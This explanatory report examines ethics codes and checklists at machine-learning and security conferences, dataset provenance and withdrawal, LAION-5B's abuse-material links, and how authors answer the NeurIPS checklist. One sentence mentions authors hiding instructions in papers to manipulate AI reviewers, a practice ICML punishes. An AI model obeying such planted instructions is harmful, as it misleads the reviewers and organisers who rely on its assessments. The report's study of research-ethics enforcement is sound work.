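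Suppose a team develops a better method of cloning voices, posts a preprint with the software, and submits the paper to the conference. The program chairs reject it on ethical grounds, but the preprint and software stay online. A start-up uses them to build a product, and one of its customers uses the product to impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. The code covers the submission and the team's conduct in producing it, but not the start-up or its customer. It would not have covered the team either if they had published on their own website instead of submitting to the conference.

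The preprint in this example is within the rules, because under the handbook NeurIPS does not reject papers for having appeared online before review. Researchers whose papers are rejected can also choose to make them public, marked as rejected, on OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews. So although the human-rights clause prohibits the "circulation" of some work, the conference can control only its own programme and proceedings.

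Rejecting a paper does even less to contain it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another of the field's main conferences. Under its 2027 author guidelines, ICLR will make all submissions public, whether or not it accepts them. Papers withdrawn after the deadline also stay public and cannot be deleted. Submitting a paper that contains a dangerous method therefore publishes the method.

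ICLR's code is broader than NeurIPS's in one respect, because it applies to speakers, sponsors and attendees as well as to authors, reviewers and organisers. In principle, ICLR could therefore raise concerns with a company that sponsors the conference but submits no papers. However, the power the code spells out is to reject scientific work or refuse its presentation, which wouldn't be much use against such a sponsor.

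### What other venues require in 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted its policy from the NeurIPS code but expects less of authors in some respects. ICML's *Research Ethics* says authors should make a "reasonable effort" to identify risks directly associated with their work and explain their decisions. It strongly encourages them to propose mitigations where feasible, but they needn't deal comprehensively with speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods. That exception is sensible for a convergence proof, but researchers presenting a general-purpose language model could claim it too, and such models can be misused in some of the most serious ways.

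NeurIPS refuses papers whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, while ICML asks for a thoughtful discussion of the risks. ICML is also more specific about the law. It makes authors responsible for complying with the EU's AI Act where it applies and lists the practices the Act bans, such as building facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping. Reviewers can check a paper against that list more easily than against a general ban on illegal activity.

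ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system shared by conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), tells ethics reviewers in its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* to describe each problem in terms of the association's code of ethics and to suggest how the authors could address it. In one example of an inadequate review, the reviewer objects that a paper will lead to biased medical diagnoses but does not identify the relevant part of the code or propose a remedy. In an example of a good review, the paper presents a system that could reveal, or wrongly suggest, that someone is gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way for the authors to avoid the harm and concludes that the best they can do is promise not to release the model, data and code.

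These guidelines require ethics reviewers to explain their objections, which protects authors from objections based on personal taste or one country's law. But they define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. A reviewer who applies that definition strictly would have to accept a harmful practice if most researchers already follow it.

Security conferences impose the most detailed duties. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) reports that they strengthened their rules after controversies including the censorship measurements at SIGCOMM and the Linux kernel patches. The USENIX Security Symposium requires an appendix titled "Ethical Considerations" in every paper, and expects authors to analyse the effects on each stakeholder group or justify another approach (USENIX, *Announcement and Call for Papers*,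 2026).

The table compares what these venues require of every submission with the powers they reserve. Desk rejection means turning a paper down without a full review.

| Venue | Required of every submission | Stated power to reject |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Completed checklist | Program chairs, on ethical grounds, in extreme cases |
| ICML | Impact statement | Program chairs, on ethical grounds, in extreme cases |
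| ICLR | Authors' acknowledgement of the code; an ethics statement is optional | The conference, at any point, for violations of the code |
| ACL Rolling Review | Completed checklist, with a reference to the paper or a justification for each relevant question | Desk rejection for systematic omissions |
| USENIX Security | Ethics appendix and three attestations | Desk rejection for a missing or inadequate appendix |

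The compulsory items differ a lot in substance. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML supplies a two-sentence impact statement that authors can copy word for word if their work has only familiar consequences. Authors who use it acknowledge many potential consequences, but none that they feel they must highlight. ICML warns that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper. ACL Rolling Review accepts a "no" on its checklist if authors give a proper justification, such as that they couldn't find a dataset's licence.

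Unusually, one of USENIX's attestations covers the team's next steps, including those after publication. A team that planned to sell an attack tool to any buyer would have to disclose the plan, defend it as ethical or make a false declaration. The NeurIPS code has clauses on release but requires no comparable promise about what authors will do next.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply, but they agree on little else.

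| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled ethics section | Required | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Stakeholder analysis | Required | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | – |
| Mitigations | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
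| Dual use or misuse | Conditional | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Disclosure of IRB or ethics-board review | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |

"Conditional" includes items that a venue only encourages. None of the six venues requires every author to discuss misuse, although many of the papers they publish describe attacks. AsiaCCS can reject papers but imposes none of the seven duties. Happe and Cito point out that EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devote only a sentence or two to ethics, which leaves authors unsure what an ethics statement should contain.

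### Whether open wording leaves anything to enforce

Open wording is defensible because machine-learning conferences receive proofs, robots, medical imaging systems and language models, and a rule precise enough for one could be pointless for another. A compulsory list of affected groups, for example, would add nothing to a convergence proof. ICLR presents its code as guiding principles and asks readers not to treat it as prescriptive.

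Open principles can also cover problems their drafters did not foresee. ICLR last reviewed its code in August 2020, but its rules on language model use for the 2026 conference drew on existing principles about acknowledging contributions and not making false claims. The code's general power to reject papers then applied to violations of the new rules, and penalties could include desk rejection.

Precise rules can also fail. Hantke and colleagues report that when USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, it lost more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because authors had left the section out. The organisers could not tell from a missing section whether a study had hurt anyone, and a harmful study with the right heading would have passed the same check. Hantke and colleagues also interviewed 20 members of the security research community, several of whom warned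 that over-regulation would encourage mere compliance, such as having language models write the ethics sections.

The ICLR example also supports the critics. The principle about acknowledging contributions became much easier to enforce once the organisers turned it into a specific duty to disclose the use of language models. Other venues are also strict where a breach is easy to establish. In the final checks before its 2026 conference, ACL found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature. It rejected them after people confirmed the results of an automated search. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, hiding instructions in a paper to manipulate an AI reviewer can lead to the rejection of all of an author's submissions, even if some of the co-authors didn't know.

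Those rules protect the honesty of papers and reviews, where the facts are fairly easy to settle. Even a carefully drafted rule about later misuse would be harder to enforce, because reviewers would disagree about which risks were foreseeable. Vague wording adds another difficulty. Ashurst and colleagues argue that when a rule's aim is unclear, people can't tell how to comply with it and organisers can't easily judge whether it works.

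The organisers could enforce the NeurIPS code's clauses on dataset licences and withdrawn datasets much as they stand. But there is almost nothing to enforce in the duties merely to consider safety, discrimination and the environment, unless a reviewer treats them as duties to discuss these issues.

USENIX Security offers a workable compromise. According to Happe and Cito, it requires authors to weigh the harms, explain why they decided to go ahead, and list either their mitigations or the risks they left unmitigated. These requirements set questions without prescribing the answers, so they could suit a varied field, provided that a purely theoretical paper could meet them in a line.

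Such a rule would improve disclosure more reliably than conduct. Happe and Cito examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 57% acknowledged dual use, while only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the gap isn't evidence that the rules failed. But it could well persist under them, since an author can comply by naming a danger without mitigating it. Readers would at least learn that the authors had seen the danger and published anyway, which they can't tell from a paper that doesn't mention it.

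## Checking public data and public models

The NeurIPS clauses on dataset licences and withdrawn datasets may be the easiest in the code to enforce, but only if authors and reviewers can find out where a dataset came from and whether its creators still offer it. The code's data clauses also cover public datasets, so researchers who download one have most of the same duties as a company that uses its own customers' records.

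The main exception is consent, because the clause on seeking it or explaining its absence mentions only authors who create a dataset. So a team that scrapes portraits without consent should explain why, but teams that later train on those portraits don't have to.

### Five checks on a dataset

People who reuse a dataset should find out who collected it and whether the people in it knew, even without a duty to explain. A table of benchmark scores doesn't include this information. For example, DukeMTMC is a dataset for tracking pedestrians across several cameras. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reports that researchers recorded thousands of students on Duke University's campus one day in March 2014, possibly without their knowledge.

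The creators' own account may not be enough either. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises users to look for consent problems that the creators don't mention, because concerns can change after release or arise from a new use. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that the origins of datasets published in the conference's own dataset track are often unclear, which can leave users with little information to check.

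The next check is for personal information. Under the code, datasets should expose as little identifying information as possible unless the people concerned have given informed consent. Authors should inspect the version they use, because others may have added to the original. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) traced 41 derivatives of three datasets of faces and pedestrians, counting both modified datasets and trained models. Seven of the derivatives added labels, including gender, race and "attractiveness".

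Authors should then confirm with the creators that the dataset is still available for use, which can be hard. When Peng and colleagues looked, the DukeMTMC website had disappeared, and the website for MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, contained only filler text. A dead link might mean that the creators withdrew the dataset or just that they stopped paying for hosting, so authors may have to write to them or search for news coverage.

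Reviewers can repeat this check only if they know which dataset a paper used. Only six of 60 papers that Peng and colleagues sampled gave access information such as a web address. In 42 of 446 cases, the team could not tell which dataset a citation referred to.

Authors must also comply with the dataset's licence, if there is one. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 dataset that became a standard test of face recognition, had none, so a reviewer has no terms to enforce. DukeMTMC did have a licence, but it barred only commercial use and not government use, which Peng and colleagues thought could raise similar or greater ethical concerns.

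The last check is whether the dataset represents the population the authors make claims about. LFW's creators originally stressed its diversity because it contained real-world photographs, while earlier collections mostly came from laboratories. A 2019 disclaimer on its website warned that many demographic groups were poorly represented and that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that a product was fit for sale. By then companies were using it for much the same purpose. Only 3 of the 38 results listed on the website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. Authors who relied on the original description after the disclaimer appeared would have repeated a claim that the website contradicted.

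### Checks on a public model

The code gives less guidance to researchers who build on a public model. Its clauses on withdrawal and licences mention only datasets, though a model's training set is arguably among the datasets "used for" a submission. A careful author would check the model's licence, any separate restrictions on its use, and what the developers have disclosed about its training data.

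A model's licence may not reflect the terms of its training data. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M dataset. Microsoft had released the dataset for non-commercial research only, but just three of the repositories repeated that restriction. The other 18 had licences that allow commercial use. Someone who read only the repository's licence would usually have missed the original restriction, and might not have learned that Microsoft had withdrawn the dataset.

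It is unclear whether such a restriction on a dataset binds people who use only a model trained on it. When users asked the makers of two popular software libraries, a PyTorch representative passed on legal guidance that a trained model might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but added that there was no official answer. A Keras representative said that models generally have their own licences and advised people to consult a lawyer. Peng and colleagues call their evidence of commercial use tentative and anecdotal, but Narayanan writes in CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* that many companies get around research-only licences by using models trained on the data.

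Often nobody outside the developer can check the training data. LAION (2024), a non-profit organisation that builds open datasets, complained that the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma let people download the models but don't disclose the training data. Authors who use such a model can't tell whether it was trained on a withdrawn dataset, and should say so in the paper. Rejecting every paper that relies on such a model would exclude a large part of the field, so a conference can realistically ask for little more than that statement.

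### How withdrawn datasets stay in use

Creators can take down only the copies they control. Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M from its website in 2019, after an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace found that some of its "celebrities" were private individuals and that the pictures had come from the internet without consent. According to *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry et al., 2022), someone uploaded the dataset to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site, less than two months later.

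The same investigation led Duke University to look into DukeMTMC. The university found that the researchers had violated its IRB's requirements, and the researchers deleted the dataset. Researchers elsewhere kept using it. In a 20% sample of the relevant papers, Peng and colleagues found 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, and 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. They treat these counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative.

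Most of this use involved derived datasets. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its withdrawal in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, an earlier report on the same research. Of these, 116 used derived datasets, according to *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020). The best known, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of images of individual pedestrians cropped from the original footage, so someone who downloads it from a third party still gets images of the same students.

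These counts stop at about 2020. In 2022 Luccioni and colleagues reported that three withdrawn datasets, DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images, were still circulating widely and appearing in research, but they did not count the papers again.

Many users may not have known they were doing anything wrong. Microsoft told the press that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", and its website gave no reason. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the student newspaper, which computer-vision researchers in other countries were unlikely to read. The creators of Tiny Images gave much clearer notice. After the researchers Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found slurs among its labels and many offensive pictures, they withdrew the dataset in 2020 and published a letter asking people to stop using it and delete their copies.

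Even after that letter, it was hard to say whether researchers should use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular benchmarks derived from Tiny Images. The NeurIPS clause covers datasets "taken down by the original author", and their creators have not taken them down, so a literal reading allows both. This seems reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are animals and vehicles. It seems less reasonable for CIFAR-100, which includes pictures of people who are no more likely to have consented than anyone else in Tiny Images.

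NeurIPS would do better to judge a derivative of a withdrawn dataset by whether the reason for the withdrawal also applies to it, though reviewers can do this only when the creators have given a reason. Banning all derivatives would remove a standard benchmark for little benefit, and ignoring them would miss most of the continuing use of DukeMTMC.

Luccioni and colleagues therefore propose that creators who withdraw a dataset publish a report explaining why and listing the affected derivatives, and that a central repository keep these reports. Conferences could then require authors to affirm that they had used no withdrawn datasets, or risk rejection. The proposal also allows controlled access after withdrawal, because researchers may need a dataset to study the systems built with it. NeurIPS permits such use through its exception for audits and critical assessment.

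### LAION-5B

NeurIPS reviewed LAION-5B, a dataset that its creators later had to withdraw. It contains the web addresses and captions of 5.85 billion images, which LAION selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. LAION-5B won one of the two prizes for outstanding papers in the conference's dataset track (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*).

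In the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, the dataset's creators write that the University of Washington's human-subjects office told them they didn't need IRB review, because the data were public and they did not intervene with the people depicted. They add that the NeurIPS ethics review found no serious ethical issues.

The creators said in the datasheet that they had notified nobody in the pictures. They argued that website owners consent to crawling if they don't block it, but conceded that the people in the photographs might never have agreed to the upload. They also acknowledged that an organisation with face-recognition data could identify some of these people, and that the collection contained sexually explicit and abusive material.

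An author who checked only the dataset's licence would have missed two caveats. LAION chose CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use, but warned in the *LAION-5B* datasheet that nobody should put a model into production using the uncurated dataset. LAION also stated that it did not own the copyright in the images or text, so the licence covered only its own list.

Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) that the dataset included many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material. He compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of the images with databases of known material, and used classifiers and searches for similar images to find further candidates. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

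LAION (2023) pointed out that its datasets contained links and no images. But people who train a model on such a dataset have to download the images, which leaves copies on many machines. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* observes that such a dataset is hard to clean or withdraw because no central authority hosts the data.

LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023 and released a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing its records with more than 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and others from Thiel. LAION had already computed hashes for its own images, so it could do this without opening any links. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children, and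 millions of other entries that its filters had marked as probably unsafe. Researchers must now give their affiliation before downloading either version.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to material known to its partners in July 2024, and thinks many of them were already dead. The figure doesn't cover images that nobody had reported. LAION used exact hashes, which change if someone resizes or recompresses a picture, so it may have missed some altered copies. The revised dataset is safer than the original, but LAION can't guarantee that it contains no links to illegal material.

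NeurIPS could have required a check against known hashes before accepting the paper. This might well have caught many of the links. LAION has found that filters alone are unreliable, and it now recommends the hash check to anyone who builds a dataset from the web. But according to the datasheet, distribution began on 31 March 2022, months before the conference chose its papers. Rejecting the paper would have denied LAION a publication and a prize, but it would not have recalled the copies already distributed.

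Since the withdrawal, the conference has been able to ask authors which version they used and refuse papers that use the original. It could also require authors with old copies to clean them. LAION explains how to do this safely, by comparing the old list with the new one and deleting every entry that appears only in the old one. This deletes tens of millions of links, most of them harmless, so it doesn't reveal which ones led to illegal material. The exception for audits is less useful here than usual, because a conference's permission doesn't make it lawful to possess the images.

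A conference rule can do much less about models. According to *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), Thiel's report advised that developers deprecate models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and that distributors stop offering them where feasible. Cleaning the dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. The NeurIPS clause on withdrawn datasets doesn't mention such models, and even if the conference banned them from its papers, people could still download and run them.

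Regulators have stronger powers than conferences, which can at most decline to publish the research. Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission required Ever, a photo-storage company, to delete both the pictures of users who had closed their accounts and the models it had developed with users' pictures.

### The metadata rule for new datasets

Since 2026, NeurIPS has required new datasets submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets track to include Responsible AI metadata, which covers matters such as bias and intended use (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). This metadata goes in the Croissant file, a standard, machine-readable description of the dataset that NeurIPS already required.

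NeurIPS reported that few authors supplied this metadata when it was optional in 2025. Even the licence was unrecorded in 11.9% of cases. In a survey answered by 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers, 11% said they had judged datasets from the papers alone.

The NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines list eight required fields. The official validator checks whether the file is valid and sufficiently complete, and whether software can load the data. The table shows what authors must supply in each field and how much of it a machine could verify, with the validator or other tools.

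| Field | What authors supply | What a machine could verify |
|---|---|---|
| Data limitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses they advise against | That the field contains text |
| Data biases | Known or suspected biases, and groups that are over- or under-represented | That the field contains text; group sizes, if the data have labels |
| Personal or sensitive information | Details such as age, health, religion or political beliefs | That the field contains text; obvious items such as email addresses |
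| Data use cases | What the data should measure, evidence that they do, and which uses the authors have validated | That the field contains text |
| Social impact | Possible benefits and harms, including misuse, and any mitigations | That the field contains text |
| Synthetic data | Whether the dataset contains any | That the answer is true or false in form, but not whether it is correct |
| Source datasets | Addresses of the datasets from which this one derives | That the addresses work, and whether they match a list of withdrawn datasets |
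| Provenance activities | How people or software collected, cleaned and labelled the data | That the field contains text |

Software is more useful for checking the core fields, which cover the licence and the files' location and structure. It can download a file and confirm that the contents match the description. It can also recognise a standard licence, though it can't tell whether the authors had the right to grant it.

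The rest depends on honest authors and attentive reviewers. According to NeurIPS, reviewers will check that the Responsible AI information is present, and its absence may be grounds for rejection. An invalid file or inaccessible data can lead to desk rejection. The conference can therefore enforce disclosure fairly strictly, but an author can complete the second field by writing "no known biases", whether or not that is true.

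The field for source datasets could help most with withdrawn data. If the creators of DukeMTMC-ReID had filed such a record, anyone could have traced their dataset to the original. But none of the eight fields is specifically about consent, and the rule applies only to submissions that contribute a dataset, so a main-track paper that trains on a ten-year-old collection of faces doesn't need to file a record.

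Better documentation would probably not have prevented the problem with LAION-5B. Its 2022 datasheet already covered most of these topics, including the explicit content and the risk that someone could identify people. The dataset's creators didn't report the illegal links because they didn't know about them, and finding them required searching the data itself.

### Why the dataset track's flag rate fell

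Reviewers flagged a smaller share of dataset papers for ethics review in 2023 than in 2022, which may be a sign that authors have become more careful. According to NeurIPS, reviewers flagged 112 of 447 submissions to the track (25.06%) in 2022 and 107 of 976 (10.96%) in 2023. The chairs of the 2023 ethics review were "heartened" by the drop and interpreted it, along with a small fall across the whole conference, to mean that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

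They may be right, since the conference had published its code that spring and authors had seen several years of ethics review. But the same figures could have other causes.

The rate of flagged papers may have fallen because the mix of papers changed. Submissions more than doubled, and if many of the new ones contained mathematics problems or simulated robots, the rate would have fallen even if nobody had become more careful with pictures of people. But growth alone can't easily explain the whole drop, because reviewers flagged five fewer papers than the year before despite having 529 more to read. The additional papers would have needed to be almost free of concerns. A broader shift in subject matter could have had this effect, but the chairs' figures don't break the track down by topic.

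Reviewers may also have raised fewer false alarms. The chairs of the 2022 ethics review, Luccioni and colleagues, reported that 50 of the flagged dataset papers had no apparent ethical issue and 31 had confirmed problems. Those 31 were about 7% of the track's submissions. At that rate, about 68 of the 2023 submissions would have had confirmed problems, well below the 107 that reviewers flagged. The share of papers with real problems could therefore have stayed the same while reviewers flagged papers more accurately.

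The rules for flagging changed in 2023 to require main-track reviewers to name at least one specific area of concern. That probably discouraged casual flags in the main track, where many flagged papers in 2022 had no area marked. It is a poor explanation for the dataset track, because the chairs announced the change only for the main track and every dataset paper that reviewers flagged in 2022 already had an area marked.

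The size of the drop is uncertain too. Luccioni and colleagues counted 81 flagged dataset papers in 2022, not 112. Neither report explains the difference. With the lower number, the rate fell from about 18% to 11%, a much smaller but still substantial drop.

The main track's flag rate only fell from 3.48% to 3.20%, which offers little support for the chairs' reading. If researchers in general had become more careful, that rate should have fallen noticeably too. People who build datasets may have improved faster than everyone else, since ethics reviewers had often asked them for better documentation. Testing this would require the same ethics reviewers to assess a random sample of dataset papers from both years without knowing each paper's year.

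## Answering the checklist

An author who has traced a dataset's origin, licence and current status already has much of the information that belongs in the NeurIPS paper checklist. But someone who has done none of this work can fill in the form in a few minutes and may give answers that look much the same.

The 2026 checklist comes with the paper template from NeurIPS (2026) and has 16 questions. Authors answer each one with yes, no or N/A and justify every answer, including N/A, in a sentence or two. If they answer yes, they should point to the section of the paper with the details. Reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers can all see the answers, and the conference publishes a final version with the paper.

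NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that leave out the checklist, but answering no to a question rarely leads to rejection. The organisers call a no "perfectly acceptable" if the authors justify it properly, for example by explaining that error bars would have taken too much computing. They warn that reviewers will look unfavourably on a no to only two questions, both about scientific quality: whether the paper's claims match its results, and whether readers could reproduce its experiments. A no on the code of ethics is still riskier than a no on error bars, because the conference reserves the right to refuse work that violates the code.

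### The seven questions on ethics

Questions 9 to 15 cover the Code of Ethics, the work's effects on society, the materials authors use or release, and human participants.

| Question | What "yes" means | What "N/A" means |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Code of ethics | The research conforms to the code "in every respect" | The authors have not reviewed the code |
| 10. Broader impacts | The paper discusses both possible benefits and possible harms to society | The work has no societal impact |
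| 11. Safeguards | The paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse | The paper poses no such risk |
| 12. Licences for existing assets | The authors credit the creators of the code, data and models they used, state the licences and respect the terms | The paper uses no existing assets |
| 13. New assets | Good documentation accompanies any new dataset, code or model | The paper releases no new assets |
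| 14. Crowdsourcing and human subjects | The paper includes the instructions to participants and details of any pay | The work involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects |
| 15. IRB approval | The paper describes the risks to participants, whether they knew of them, and whether an IRB or equivalent approved the study | The work involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects |

On the question about the Code of Ethics, N/A means that the authors haven't reviewed the code, whereas elsewhere on the checklist it means that a question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available. A theorist who chooses N/A because a proof seems to raise no ethical issues is therefore declaring that they haven't read the code. They should read it, and will probably then be able to answer yes.

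Authors who answer no to the question about the Code of Ethics should explain the special circumstances that required them to deviate from it. NeurIPS gives no examples of such circumstances, though it reminds authors to protect their anonymity if the reason involves their country's laws.

Authors claim more by answering yes to the code question than by answering yes to most of the others. They can truthfully say that a paper discusses its societal impacts even if the discussion is poor, but when they say that the research conforms to the code in every respect, they vouch for everything they did, including how they paid annotators and where they got the data. The code question is also the only one that covers withdrawn datasets, since the licence question is about credit and terms of use.

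The difference between "no" and "N/A" matters most for the question on broader impacts, where "no" means that the paper doesn't discuss its impacts and "N/A" means that it has none. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational. A paper on a generic training algorithm needn't point out that the algorithm could help people make deepfakes faster, but a paper that improves the quality of image generators should mention deepfakes if its authors see a direct path to them.

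Researchers with fairly similar papers interpret this guidance differently. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) and *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, both answer "N/A" because any impacts would come through other people's use of the models. "No" would be more accurate, since an indirect impact is still an impact. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives much the same reason but answers "no". *LOFT* (2026), another fine-tuning method, answers "yes" because an appendix acknowledges that cheaper adaptation of models could also enable harmful uses. The answers for the two fine-tuning methods differ mainly because their authors understood the question differently, so counting only the ticked boxes could wrongly suggest that the methods differ in their consequences.

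The NeurIPS checklist question on safeguards lists pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples of releases with a high risk of misuse, so authors who release a fine-tuned language model need a good reason to answer N/A. NeurIPS accepts that many papers need no safeguards and that effective ones are hard to provide, but it asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

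Authors who think only about the federal definition of human subjects may answer the two questions on participants wrongly. A team that hires crowdworkers to mark bicycles in photographs probably has no human subjects, but it does use crowdsourcing, so N/A would be wrong on both questions. The team should report its instructions and pay, and explain why it didn't need a board's approval. If a board approved a study, the authors must leave the institution's name out of the initial submission to stay anonymous, so a reviewer can't check the approval with the board.

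The checklist is poorly suited to experiments on a company's own users. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes AI agents that redesigned a system for ranking search suggestions on a major platform. The team tested the new version on live users for about a week and found that search volume rose by 0.23%. They answered N/A to both checklist questions on participants, explaining that they recruited and paid nobody and that the work "was not classified as human-subjects research". They don't say who made that classification.

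The Common Rule probably doesn't apply here, but the NeurIPS clause on participants covers people who interact with a technical system. A fuller answer would have mentioned the live test and the role of whoever decided that the test needed no review.

### A worked answer

Suppose a team fine-tunes a public language model on a public collection of political fundraising emails and plans to release the fine-tuned model. It might answer yes to the checklist question about the code and write, "We use only public data and a public model, and the research involves no human subjects."

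Many published justifications are close to this. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026), which diagnoses a fault in one component of language models, concludes that the work conforms to the code because it uses public data and a public model and involves no human subjects or private data. The conclusion is probably right, since the paper analyses an existing component and introduces no new capability. But the same justification would fit a model trained to write fraudulent appeals to pensioners, as long as the training emails were public, so a reviewer cannot use it to tell a harmless project from a harmful one.

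The conclusion doesn't follow from these facts, even when it is true. The people who wrote the emails may have withdrawn them or restricted their use, the model's licence may forbid some uses, and the absence of human subjects settles only the two clauses on participants. The sentence also omits what the new model can do and who will get it. An ethics board's approval wouldn't supply that information. ACL Rolling Review tells authors they may still need to discuss a study's societal impact after a board has approved it.

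Suppose the team has now made the checks and decided how to release the model. A sound justification could read:

> We reviewed the Code of Ethics and confirmed that the emails' creators still offer them under a licence that permits this use (Section 3). We removed donors' names and contact details and report which campaigns the collection under-represents (Appendix B). Because the model could help people write fraudulent appeals, we give the weights only to researchers who apply and accept our terms of use (Section 6).

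The answer still fits within two sentences. A reviewer can look up the licence, read the appendix and judge whether the restriction on the weights is adequate, but can't confirm that the team removed every name. Anyone who later obtains the data could check that. If the team's checks had found a problem, such as a licence that prohibited training models, the team could not honestly have written this answer. It would have had to use other data, get permission or answer no.

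The table shows how the team might answer the other six questions.

| Question | Weak answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Broader impacts | N/A: the model is a research prototype | Yes: Section 6 covers cheaper campaigning for small groups, and fraud and political manipulation |
| Safeguards | N/A: the original model is already public | Yes: Section 6 describes the application process and terms of use |
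| Licences | Yes: all assets are public | Yes: Section 3 gives the version, web address and licence of the emails and the model |
| New assets | Yes: we will release the model | Yes: Appendix C describes the model's training, limits and licence, and states that the emails' writers did not give consent |
| Crowdsourcing and human subjects | N/A, although crowdworkers rated the model's emails | Yes: Appendix D contains the instructions and hourly pay |
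| IRB approval | N/A, for the same reason | Yes: Appendix D describes the risks to the raters and the board's decision that the study was exempt |

The team's whole aim was to make the model more persuasive, so its answer on safeguards should assess the risk of the new version. The weak answer relies on the old version being available, and it is the most tempting one because people can already misuse that model. The next section explains how to assess the new version's risk.

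*ReviewGuard* is a real paper of this type. The team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a public language model, on reviews of 20,861 papers from OpenReview, then trained it further to give high ratings to papers that went on to attract many citations. The team answered yes to the checklist question on licences, explaining that all the assets are public and that it followed their terms. The explanation names the three sources but gives no licences and points to no section. In its answer on new assets, the team promises a fully documented dataset but doesn't mention whether the reviewers had agreed to this use, which NeurIPS wants authors to discuss.

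None of this shows that the team breached the code, and other parts of the paper may contain the missing details. Elsewhere on the form, the team disclosed two possible misuses and recommended human oversight. It could have improved its answer on the code by naming the terms that permit reuse of the reviews, explaining how it handled the information about authors in the dataset, and repeating the two risks instead of reporting none.

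Some published answers are already nearly sound. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) names the two benchmarks used under their stated terms, states that no models were released, describes the annotators' task and points to a section on pay. The answer on pay is still loose, because annotators received "standard market rates" while the code requires at least the minimum wage, and the market rate for crowdwork can be lower. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), on a method for editing facts stored in a language model, specifies that its authors will release code and instructions but no edited models. Anyone can check that promise later. The answer leaves open what other people could do with the code, which belongs under broader impacts.

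Other justifications merely repeat the answer. Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) present *ARA*, a system of AI agents that assesses whether papers contain enough detail to be reproduced. They write only that they reviewed and followed the code. On safeguards, they answer that their method and dataset have no risk of misuse. Both statements may be true, but neither includes evidence that a reader could check.

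### Checklists at EMNLP 2025

EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing, published the checklists of the papers it accepted in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), the largest study of how common weak answers are, analysed 3,214 of these checklists, which contained 73,922 responses. The papers came from the main track and from Findings, a second track for papers with narrower contributions or less exhaustive evaluations. A language model extracted the answers, and the researchers found only three errors when they compared 2,911 extracted items with the originals by hand.

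EMNLP uses the ACL's checklist, which is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS one. It has no question about whether the research conforms to a code of ethics. Its closest equivalent to the NeurIPS ethics questions is whether the paper discusses potential risks of the work. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed such risks.

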